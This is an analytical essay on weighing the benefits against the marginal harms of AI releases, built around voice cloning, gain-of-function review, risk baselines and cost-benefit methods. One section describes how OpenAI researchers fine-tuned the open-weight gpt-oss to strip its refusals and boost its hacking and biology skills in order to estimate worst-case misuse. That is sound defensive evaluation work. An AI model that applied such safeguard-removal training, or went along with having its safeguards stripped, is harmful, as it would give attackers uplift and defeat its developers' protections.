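The evidence supports a smaller claim than the slogan makes: patients who will soon lose their speech can keep a recognizable voice, even when they have too little time or strength for older methods. It is still unclear whether this improves their lives more than a good stock voice would. This benefit is a good reason to give clinics and patients access, but it lends little support to a service that lets strangers copy any voice.

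### How reviewers tested the benefits of risky virus research

Biologists faced a similar problem with gain-of-function research, experiments that give a virus a new or stronger trait, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with vaccines and pandemic warnings, while critics feared accidents and misuse. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* called for quantitative risk–benefit analysis and criticized the lack of any public analysis, although US health department rules required one for some bird flu experiments.

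In October 2014 the US government paused federal funding for the riskiest of these experiments. The National Institutes of Health then paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million to assess their risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The assessment was 1,001 pages long. NSABB (2016), the government's biosecurity advisory board, had advised on its design and used the findings in its own recommendations.

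In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) explained that his team at Gryphon looked at each altered trait separately, rather than asking whether virology was worthwhile, and compared the benefits with those of alternative research and innovations. The team collected every argument for and against from the published debate, contacted the people who had made them, and tried to confirm or refute each one. It also interviewed researchers and specialists in vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance.

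The answers varied a lot from one benefit to the next:

- Making flu viruses grow better was "uniquely critical" to producing enough vaccine, and the only way to improve production capacity in the near term.
- Testing whether viruses could escape drugs in development was also uniquely critical, because developers needed the results to get new drugs approved.
- Similar experiments also informed advice on which existing drugs to use, but other methods could do this too.
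- Making animal flu viruses more infectious, transmissible or virulent helped experts judge which strains might cause a pandemic. Other data contributed more, although these experiments were particularly helpful when a virus first emerged.

Assessing gain-of-function research trait by trait, rather than giving a single verdict, made the debate much more precise. There was a strong case for the work on vaccine production. The benefit of making bird flu more transmissible was less distinctive, and Casagrande found that this work could significantly increase the risk of a pandemic. He cautioned that traits can be linked, so their risks and benefits may be linked as well.

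Critics found weaknesses in both the process and the claimed benefits. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, complained that outsiders had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages. Outsiders can't fully scrutinize an assessment if they can't finish reading it before the deadline. Klotz examined only the chapter on laboratory accidents, so his critique doesn't test the benefits.

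*Why Do Exceptionally Dangerous Gain-of-Function Experiments in Influenza?* accepts that only these experiments can answer certain questions, but argues that the questions are narrow and unlikely to do much for vaccine production or pandemic prediction. This is a serious objection to relying on uniqueness, since a benefit may be small even if there is no other way to get it. The paper adds that safer methods had already produced similar versions of virtually every finding that supporters cited. Casagrande's summary gives numerical estimates for laboratory accidents but describes the benefits only in words, which makes the size of the benefits hard to judge.

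Five years after researchers published methods for making bird flu transmissible, Adam, Magee and colleagues argued in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (2017) that the expected benefits had not yet materialized. Supporters could still answer that the benefits would come later. If the original claim had included a deadline, both sides could have checked whether the benefits had arrived by then.

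Comparisons with alternatives also depend on how much work people have put into them. *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) summarizes Gryphon's interviews with 86 people involved in the issue. Researchers said they wanted to use weakened or substitute viruses where possible, but often didn't know whether the results would hold for the real ones. Studies to find out were hard to fund and publish because reviewers did not consider them groundbreaking. A claim that there is no good alternative may therefore mean that nobody has funded a test of one. Reviewers of AI capabilities could face the same problem, since a company has little commercial reason to prove that a more limited product would be enough.

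The cost of such an assessment shouldn't deter a frontier developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Time is a bigger obstacle, because Gryphon's study took eight months and AI companies often release new models faster than that. But a reviewer can assess a capability such as voice cloning once, then update the findings when a new model makes it better or cheaper.

### Signs of a weak claim

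If a claim doesn't say who will benefit, a reviewer can't tell whom to ask about it. When a developer says that a video generator will "empower creators", that could mean film students, advertisers or people who post jokes, and testing the benefit to each group would require different evidence. OpenAI's promise that custom voices would help organizations keep a recognizable brand voice did identify who would benefit, but it included no date and no comparison with hiring an actor or using a stock voice.

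If a claimed benefit has no date attached, the developer can always say that it is still on its way. An approximate date is enough. For example, the developer can say how many patients should be using their cloned voices after a year. Without a comparison with older tools, the release also gets credit for what those tools already did.

The most misleading sign is a list of benefits that belong to the whole field. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* describes a case from the gain-of-function debate, in which defenders of the research cited approved medical products, including COVID-19 vaccines that used a harmless carrier virus. The paper counters that nobody had feared a pandemic from that work, and that none of the listed products came from creating or enhancing a potential pandemic virus. Approved products are a narrow measure of benefit, since research can also improve surveillance,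 but the objection to the list is sound. An AI company would make the same mistake if it cited the $172 billion surplus from all AI tools to defend a video app. A reviewer can catch this by asking, as with the package argument, whether each listed benefit would still arrive without this feature.

A badly stated claim may still be true, and people find uses nobody predicted for new tools. The reviewer can ask the developer to restate the claim, specifying who would benefit, when, and compared with what. If the developer can't, the reviewer should treat the benefit as unknown, not large, when weighing it against the harm.

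## Estimating the harm that a release would add

Swindlers phoned people and pretended to be relatives in trouble long before voice cloning existed, so the marginal risk of a new cloning tool is only the extra fraud it causes. Absolute risk is the total from all sources. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Catastrophes are too rare to provide good data on their absolute probability, but a tester can compare two models directly. The estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, which is the situation the reviewer compares with the release.

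### Six steps from a threat to an estimate

The most widely used procedure comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from threat modeling in computer security and wrote it for open-weight models, but it works for other releases too. Applied to voice cloning, the six steps might look like this:

1. Identify the threat. The reviewer names the misuse, the people who would attempt it and their resources. One example is a lone swindler who phones parents in their daughter's voice.
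2. Establish the existing risk. Some swindlers already succeed without cloning, or with a rival's tool.
3. List the existing defenses. A bank may delay an unusual transfer, and a suspicious parent may hang up and call the daughter back.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The new tool may let swindlers do something they couldn't do before, or defeat a defense that used to work. It may also just duplicate what they had.
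5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Families could agree on a password, for instance, though many never will.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast the tools will improve and whether banks will keep up.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security holes and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers already had automated tools for finding security holes, defenders could use the new models as well, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for this purpose. Fake sexual images had been possible for years with image editors, but open models let people without any skill produce them, and the models run on ordinary laptops and phones.

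Kapoor and colleagues reached their security verdict in February 2024, and a reviewer could not reuse it today. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved. Mythos Preview and Opus 5 have since shown how well a model can write exploits. Those models are closed, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six months to a year. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, a later reader can see which part of the analysis no longer holds.

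Many analyses skip steps. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They stressed that these studies couldn't show an increase in risk on their own, though they weren't necessarily wrong. Zhang finds a similar gap at the first step, where developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague. He proposes specifying the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. These details can change the result, since a model that greatly helps a beginner may not help a government laboratory at all.

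The procedure covers only harms that somebody has thought of. It also doesn't weigh harm against benefit.

### Measuring the difference

An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. Researchers typically split volunteers into groups, give one group the model and compare the results. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that tested whether language models made it easier to get the information needed for a biological attack. Neither found a significant improvement over internet access alone. These results were reassuring about the models of the time, but a small study can miss a real effect, and later models are far more capable. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may not be the main obstacle for attackers. If so, how well people gather information is weak evidence of whether they could carry out the laboratory work.

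The comparison group matters as much as the task. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* notes that such studies usually compare a model with web search, and suggests that other available models could be a more useful comparison for a particular release.

 

Suppose 10% of volunteers complete a task with a search engine, 18% with the best existing model and 20% with the new one. The new model adds ten percentage points over the search engine and two over the best existing model. Both figures are correct, so a developer that reports only one should say which baseline it used.

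Reviewers should also state the increase in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Researchers can build a numerical model when an experiment would be too dangerous or too slow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each part of a harmful scenario in which no one uses language models, based on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice, and then estimates what the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small company. It compares a world in which attackers get no significant help from AI with one in which they all use it fully. This comparison is a good way to find the step where AI helps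 most, but it measures the effect of AI as a whole. To judge a single release, a reviewer would have to rerun the calculation with and without that release.

Comparing a new model's test scores with those of its rivals is much cheaper than recruiting volunteers, and a developer can do it in the weeks before launch. But the tests usually substitute a harmless task for the dangerous one, and a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

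Incident data records real harm, including abuses that testers didn't anticipate, but it becomes available only after launch. The counts are incomplete because some victims never report a fraud or never learn that the voice was fake. A rise in reports also doesn't prove that the new tool caused it, since criminals may have used another one. If the model's weights are open, the developer can't see how people use it and has to rely on indirect signs, such as abuse of similar services or altered copies on public websites.

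### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could retrain them, so testing only the released versions would have missed much of the danger. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company tried to determine whether attackers could train the larger model further until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as giving novices meaningful extra help that lets them create known biological threats.

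*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers took the role of an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

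The researchers compared the resulting models with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. In biology, they also compared them with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Comparison | Result for gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3, OpenAI's own biology tests | One point better on one test after malicious training, worse on the rest |
| o3, biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average after malicious training |
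| DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser, SecureBio tests | About 3 to 5 points better after malicious training |
| Open models, OpenAI's biology tests | Generally the most capable after malicious training; before it and without a browser, a rival came close or did better on most tests |
| o3, hacking tests | No better on any test, and no model solved the simulated networks without hints |

OpenAI answered no to both questions. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and that this finding contributed to the decision to publish.

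The researchers were unusually thorough in testing what an attacker could turn the model into, and they were open about the study's limits. They had not given the rival models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do, which would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. Other limitations could have led them to underestimate the danger of gpt-oss. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and an attacker might have gained more by restoring biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Some results had margins of error several points wide. The researchers also compared only test scores, although they acknowledged that how easy a model is to use or modify could affect the risk.

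The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was safely below the threshold for a High rating. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and noted that o3 had already beaten expert baselines in three of four biology evaluations. METR asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders could therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model was to the threshold. OpenAI could also monitor and restrict o3, but not downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

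METR's review was narrow. OpenAI limited it to improvements the company could make within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations and considered six urgent. It found that OpenAI had carried out five of those and partly addressed the sixth, which concerned criteria. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

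### When many small steps add up

The reasoning behind the gpt-oss release has a weakness, which Wallace and colleagues themselves identified. A series of open-weight releases could gradually reach dangerous levels without any one of them making a clear leap. Suppose a policy accepts any release that raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by no more than two percentage points over the best model already available. Ten releases in a row could be correctly assessed and pass, together raising the chance from 1% to 21%, without anyone having assessed the 20-point rise.

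Critics often call this the "boiling frog" problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that it could let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry, partly because developers don't share a baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with earlier open-weight releases a "slippery slope". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also acknowledges that a moving baseline may lead to "risk creep".

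The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes a more radical complaint. It argues that, with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total, and if the total is intolerable, a tenth of it may be too. This arithmetic works better for risks that add up, such as the chance that a developer loses control of its own model, than for misuse. An attacker may need only one careless developer, in which case restraint by the others would achieve little. That is a reason for developers to agree on limits together, because otherwise each can excuse its own release by pointing to the rest.

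One solution is to fix the baseline at a date, so that the tenth release in the example would show the full 20-point rise. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use, and recommends that they do.

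The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline can also count harm that would occur even if the release were refused. If a model that anyone can download already gives novices nearly the same help, withholding another may protect very few people. It is better to report both the change in risk since the last release, which shows what this decision would do, and the change since a fixed date, which shows how much risk has built up.

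A cumulative limit would apply to the second figure. If the limit in the example were ten points, the first five releases would pass and the sixth would not, even though it added no more than the others. Its developer would understandably find this unfair. Someone would also have to keep the tally across companies, and stopping the sixth release would not remove the five already in circulation. The limit for open weights therefore has to leave room for error. It could still allow later releases if defenses improved, for example if more companies that sell synthetic DNA checked orders for dangerous sequences.

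### Cheaper, easier and more widespread

A release can also increase harm without enabling a new kind of harm. The total loss from a fraud depends on the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the average loss per success. Suppose a gang makes 1,000 calls a month with cloned voices, 2% of the calls succeed, and each success brings in $5,000. Victims then lose $100,000 a month. If a new tool produces voices that are no more convincing but lets the gang make 20,000 calls a month, the loss rises to $2 million. Evaluators who compared only the quality of the voices would find no added risk.

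Kapoor and colleagues note that a bot on the messaging app Telegram had already used older techniques to make more than 100,000 fake sexualized images of women. Open image models made the problem worse, because once somebody had adapted one to depict a particular person, people with no expertise could use it. An attacker's skill therefore matters less than it may seem, since one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else.

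Williams and colleagues explain why releasing a second dangerous model can add harm even when one is already on the market. Criminals may not know about the first model, may find it hard to switch to, or may get more from using the two together. Models can also cause harm by accident. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful health advice, the number of people hurt is likely to grow with the number who use it.

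Wider distribution doesn't always multiply harm. If free voice cloning is already easy to find, one more website may hardly change the number of fraudulent calls. Some defenses also work well at high volume. An email filter can block a million scam messages almost as easily as a thousand. Police investigators can't handle cases that way, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm them. A reviewer should ask how much easier or cheaper the release would make each attempt, how many new people it would reach, and whether the defenses have limited capacity.

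### Open-weight practice in late 2026

The most detailed recent guidance for open-weight developers is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. The framework is fairly demanding, even though Z.AI has a commercial interest in keeping such releases acceptable. It treats malicious retraining of the kind OpenAI tried as a necessary test before release. It also calls for comparison with existing tools and closed models, which it says most current evaluations still don't do systematically.

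The framework sets stricter thresholds for releasing open weights than for offering a controlled service, because anyone can modify an open model and nobody can recall it. Developers are to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after retraining and how well society could absorb the harm. They then place the release in one of three zones. Green allows full publication, yellow calls for restricted or gradual release, and red means suspending the release.

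The amount of scrutiny depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. This saves effort on models that would add little harm, but the baseline again moves as closed models improve, so an open model with the same dangerous skill could go from the strictest treatment to the lightest without becoming any safer.

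Tse and colleagues partly address this by defining some outcomes as unacceptable regardless of how capable other models are, and by telling developers to review periodically whether accumulated risk calls for a different threshold. But they leave the threshold to the developer's overall judgment, so a company could follow the procedure carefully and still underestimate how much the risk had risen since the first release.

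## Weighing benefit against harm under uncertainty

The simplest way to compare a benefit with a harm is to convert both into money and subtract. The result depends on which forms of release the reviewer compares and on what would happen without a release.

### One feature, two ways to release it

Suppose a company has built a feature that copies any voice from a short recording. All the figures in this example are invented. If the company releases it to everyone, users gain $70 million in benefits over a year and fraud victims lose $60 million, for a net benefit of $10 million. This total excludes the swindlers' gains, since few people would count stolen money as a benefit. Withholding the feature has a net benefit of zero, so a full release looks worthwhile.

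The company could instead offer the feature only to patients whose clinics confirm that they are losing their speech. These patients account for $38 million of the benefit. Few scammers get past the checks, so fraud falls to $1 million, but the checks cost $5 million to run. The net benefit is $32 million. Full release is better than withholding the feature but worse than this restricted release, so a company that compared only full release and no release would miss the best of the three options. Opening the feature to everyone else would add $32 million in benefits and save $5 million on checks, but it would also add $59 million in fraud.

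These figures hold only if none of the benefit or fraud would have occurred without the release. The table shows how the result, in millions of dollars, changes with that assumption.

| What would happen without this release | Full release | Verified patients only |
|---|---|---|
| None of the fraud, none of the benefit | 70 − 60 = 10 | 38 − 1 − 5 = 32 |
| Half the fraud, none of the benefit | 70 − 30 = 40 | 38 − 0.5 − 5 = 32.5 |
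| Half the fraud, half the benefit | 35 − 30 = 5 | 19 − 0.5 − 5 = 13.5 |
| None of the fraud, half the benefit | 35 − 60 = −25 | 19 − 1 − 5 = 13 |

The company might point out that swindlers would commit half the fraud anyway with rival tools. Only the other half is then marginal risk, and full release wins, 40 to 32.5. But if honest customers would also get half their benefits from rival tools, full release loses again, 5 to 13.5. The company therefore has to subtract what would happen anyway from both the benefits and the harms.

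The share of fraud that would happen anyway doesn't have to equal the share of benefits that rivals would supply. If half the fraud would happen anyway, full release is the best option only if rivals would supply less than about 23% of the benefits. Both shares may also differ between groups. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. Well-funded attackers may find a substitute sooner than defenders do, while casual attackers may never look for one. An organized gang could probably switch to another voice cloner within days, but someone with a grudge against a neighbor might act only if the tool were easily available.

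### The value of being able to wait

The example treats each outcome as known. In practice, a developer often can't tell whether a release will turn out well, but may be able to find out. Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. The idea comes partly from environmental economics, where *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed it for irreversible decisions.

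The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that a landowner could turn into farmland. Nobody yet knows whether preserving the forest after waiting will be worth 320 or 60, but clearing it later will be worth 140 either way. An owner who waits to find out can preserve the forest if that is worth 320 and clear it if preserving it is worth only 60, a choice the owner loses by clearing it now.

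A release decision can work the same way. In another invented case, a release has a 70% chance of producing a gain of 40 and a 30% chance of producing a loss of 100, in millions of dollars. The developer has three options:

- It can release the capability irreversibly, for example by publishing the weights. The expected value, which is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2.
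- It can wait until it knows which case is true, and release only in the good one. If the delay costs a tenth of the gain, the expected value is 0.7 × 36 = 25.2.
- It can release the capability through a service and withdraw it if things go badly, after a loss of 10. The expected value is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25.

A reviewer who considered only permanent release or permanent refusal would choose refusal, which has a value of 0, over release, which has a value of −2. Allowing for learning raises the capability's value to about 25. Waiting and the withdrawable release are nearly tied, and the withdrawable release would come out ahead if the delay reduced the gain by 11% instead of 10%.

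Both results depend on finding out in time whether the bad case is true. If testing would catch the bad case only 80% of the time, the expected value of waiting would fall from 25.2 to 19.2. Waiting would have no benefit if testing could reveal nothing, as the OECD chapter emphasizes. For example, a company can test a voice cloner internally for a year without learning how many scammers would pay for it.

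Using a capability on a small scale may teach more than waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares these choices for businesses adopting AI. A business that waits keeps its money and its options but learns nothing about how the technology would work in its own operations. A pilot costs money but provides that knowledge. The paper also cites a warning from earlier research that a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to choose later, a limited loss and a meaningful decision still to make.

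For an AI release, this means the developer must be able to switch the capability off, must notice the harm before it grows large, and should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to withdraw the capability. A voice service clearly meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because a scammer can empty a bank account in an afternoon. If the developer withdrew the service only after a loss of 95, the option to withdraw would be nearly worthless.

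Delay can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where waiting avoids spending that might prove unnecessary but lets warming continue. A patient who will lose her larynx next month can't record her voice after the operation, so with a year's delay she would lose far more than a tenth of the gain. This is a good reason to give her access now while the company studies the risks of a public release.

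There is little evidence on how large option value is. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica where uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions about what the forests were worth mattered much more. But in a survey of 158 people about a lake in Iowa, the value of being able to learn for another year was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay for cleaner water. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the option to wait is always valuable enough to settle the decision.

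### Break-even analysis

A reviewer can often quantify some effects but not others. Break-even analysis works out how large the unknown effect would have to be to change the decision. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) recommends it to government agencies that lack the information for a full comparison. From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein, a legal scholar, ran the White House office that reviews US regulations.

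His opening example is a US rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, and perhaps as much as $924 million. The benefits it could price came to only $265 million to $396 million, with a high estimate of $595 million. On most reasonable assumptions, the shortfall was at least $200 million. The department went ahead anyway, citing effects that it couldn't price. Many of the victims were very young children, some run over by their own parents, and the cameras would also make parking easier. Break-even analysis narrows the question to whether those effects together are worth at least $200 million.

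The same method works for the voice-cloning example. In the row of the table where full release wins, it leads the patients-only option by $7.5 million. The calculation leaves out the effect on people who can no longer trust a phone call from a relative. If the release worried 5 million households, valuing that harm at more than $1.50 per household would put full release behind. Nobody knows the exact value, but it could easily be more than $1.50.

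Break-even analysis works less well when the answer falls in the middle of the plausible range. If the figure were $150 a household, reasonable people could disagree. Sunstein suggests looking for upper or lower bounds and for similar cases where someone has already estimated a value. If neither is available, the agency should identify the missing information and state the conditions under which the benefits would justify the costs. A developer could state, for example, that a release is justified only if it causes fewer than 2,000 additional frauds a year. Others could later check whether this condition held.

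### Small chances of very large losses

A rare catastrophe can dominate the calculation even if it will almost certainly never happen. Suppose a hypothetical biology tool would bring $500 million in benefits but might help someone start an epidemic that killed a million people. At $9 million for each death, roughly the figure that US agencies used in 2014, the loss would be $9 trillion. If the tool raises the chance of the epidemic by 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $900 million, which exceeds the benefit. If the increase is only 1 in 100,000, the expected loss falls to $90 million and the benefit is larger. The break-even point is an increase of 1 in 18,000, and reviewers have no test that can determine whether the tool's actual risk is above or below it.

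Cost-benefit analysis works best when analysts can estimate probabilities with reasonable confidence. They can't do so for many catastrophes, a situation known as deep uncertainty. The Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy group, describes this as a major blind spot in cost-benefit analysis.

Even with known probabilities, the answer depends on how much extra wealth is worth. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that makes people 10% richer each year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In his model, society should keep using it until

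v(c) = g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts v(c) at about 6 in the United States today. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, g/δ is 10, which is greater than 6, so it is worth using the AI for a while. As people get richer, v(c) rises until the risk is no longer worth taking.

How long society should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should use the AI for 40 years if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility). Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption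 up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

Jones says he made up the two risk figures, and he didn't set out to decide whether society should shut AI down. His model covers AI as a whole, while most single features, including voice cloning, could not plausibly cause extinction. The model is still useful for judging a capability with a small chance of disaster, because it shows that two people who agree on every test result can reach opposite conclusions.

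The acceptable risk also depends on the type of benefit. In a fuller version of the model with a one-time risk, Jones finds that faster growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9% when the coefficient is 2. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because longer lives keep their value better than extra consumption does and the potential loss is also measured in lives. A biology tool that really would save many lives can therefore justify more danger than one that would mainly make money.

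Some industries set risk acceptance criteria, or limits on tolerable risk, so that they don't have to weigh every catastrophe against a benefit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. When a risk is neither intolerable nor negligible, many safety regulators require operators to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

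AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as OpenAI's High rating for biology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* objects that a capability is only a proxy for risk, since the likelihood and severity of harm also depend on who might attack and what defenses exist. It adds that companies often leave out a safety margin for errors in testing. Both criticisms are reasonable, but a numerical limit like the one in aviation would not solve the problem by itself, because nobody has data on AI-assisted epidemics comparable to the decades of flight records that aviation regulators use.

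When probabilities are this uncertain, a reviewer can look for an option that does acceptably well across many plausible futures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions a formal version of this approach, robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. In the voice-cloning table, full release nets between −$25 million and $40 million, while the patients-only option nets between $13 million and $32.5 million. A reviewer who doesn't know which row is right has good reason to choose patients-only access, because it gives up at most $7.5 million compared with full release. Full release could give up $38 million compared with patients-only access.

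### When the winners and losers are different people

A release can also have a positive net benefit and still be unfair. In the first version of the example, full release makes users $70 million better off and fraud victims $60 million worse off. The users could compensate every victim and still be $10 million better off, but they almost certainly won't. The victims also never agreed to the risk, unlike the people who choose to use the voice cloner.

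Economists sometimes deal with this by giving extra weight to losses that fall on poorer people. The US government's November 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis recommended such weighting, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* indicates that the government later rescinded this guidance but had left similar guidance on federal spending in place at the time of writing. Any choice of weights is controversial because it means deciding how much more one person's dollar matters than another's.

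Break-even analysis can help here too. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) suggests it might be used for a regulation that fails on cost alone but helps the poor at the expense of the rich. In the voice-cloning example, full release becomes worse than withholding once a dollar lost to fraud counts for more than about $1.17 in benefits to users. Many people would give fraud losses that much extra weight, especially if the victims were elderly people losing their savings. The extra weight would hardly change the value of the patients-only option, because that option causes so little fraud.

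People can also disagree about a risk that everyone shares. Jones notes that people with low incomes would accept more danger in return for growth than rich people would, because extra consumption is worth more to them. A developer's well-paid staff are therefore a poor guide to how much risk the rest of the world would accept, and they might be too cautious as easily as too reckless.

The developer's own incentives also complicate the decision. Commey describes a private laboratory as maximizing its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. Suppose the voice-cloning company would earn $8 million from full release and $2 million from the patients-only version, after paying for the checks. It would prefer full release unless it had to cover more than about a tenth of the fraud. The cost of waiting can distort its choice in a similar way. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) finds this problem in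 a model of how long a laboratory gives defenders before a general release.

### The case against a monetary total

Some critics reject pricing benefits and harms at all. Ackerman and Heinzerling (2002) make the best-known case for this view in *Pricing the Priceless*, a paper on environmental protection that they later expanded into a book. *Your Money or Your Life*, The New Republic's review of the book, describes their objection to discounting, the practice of treating future benefits as worth less than present ones. At the rate the review mentions, about 7% a year, preventing a death in 20 years counts for about a quarter as much as preventing one today. Ackerman and Heinzerling consider this immoral because it undervalues future people.

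Sunstein distinguishes several complaints about putting a price on benefits that people often combine. Regulators may not know enough to price a benefit, such as a lower risk of a financial crisis. They may know what people would pay for it but doubt that this is the right measure of its value. Or they may believe that some goods, such as dignity, are different in kind from money, so no sum is equivalent to them.

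He illustrates the doubt about willingness to pay with people in wheelchairs, who might pay $200 a year to use public toilets without help. That figure could badly understate what independence adds to their lives. Voice cloning would raise a similar problem. A patient living on disability benefits might be able to offer only $50 for a copy of her own voice, while an advertising agency would pay $5,000 for a convenient narrator. Measured by willingness to pay, the agency's convenience would look a hundred times as valuable as the patient's voice.

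The main reply is that a decision-maker can't avoid valuing these things. A company that withholds a voice cloner has decided that the patients' benefit is worth less than the harm, even if it never writes down a number. Sunstein also argues that officials put a price on small risks, not individual lives. If each of 100,000 people would pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. He accepts that human goods differ in kind and that standard economic tools may not be good enough.

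The New Republic's reviewer adds that even if critics are right about past regulations, officials might still use cost-benefit analysis to improve current ones. Totaling benefits and harms also has the advantage of counting small benefits to many people, which developers often complain their critics undervalue.

Comparing benefits and harms in dollars is persuasive for harms such as bank fraud, where the losses are already in dollars. It is much weaker for a harm such as a fake sexual image of a schoolgirl. If thousands of her classmates would each pay a few dollars for such images, their combined payments could exceed any sum assigned to her distress, but that would not justify the release. A reviewer can treat some harms as limits that no amount of customer demand can override, and use money to compare the remaining options. People will disagree about which harms belong in that category,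 but they can debate it openly.

### How the US drug regulator does it

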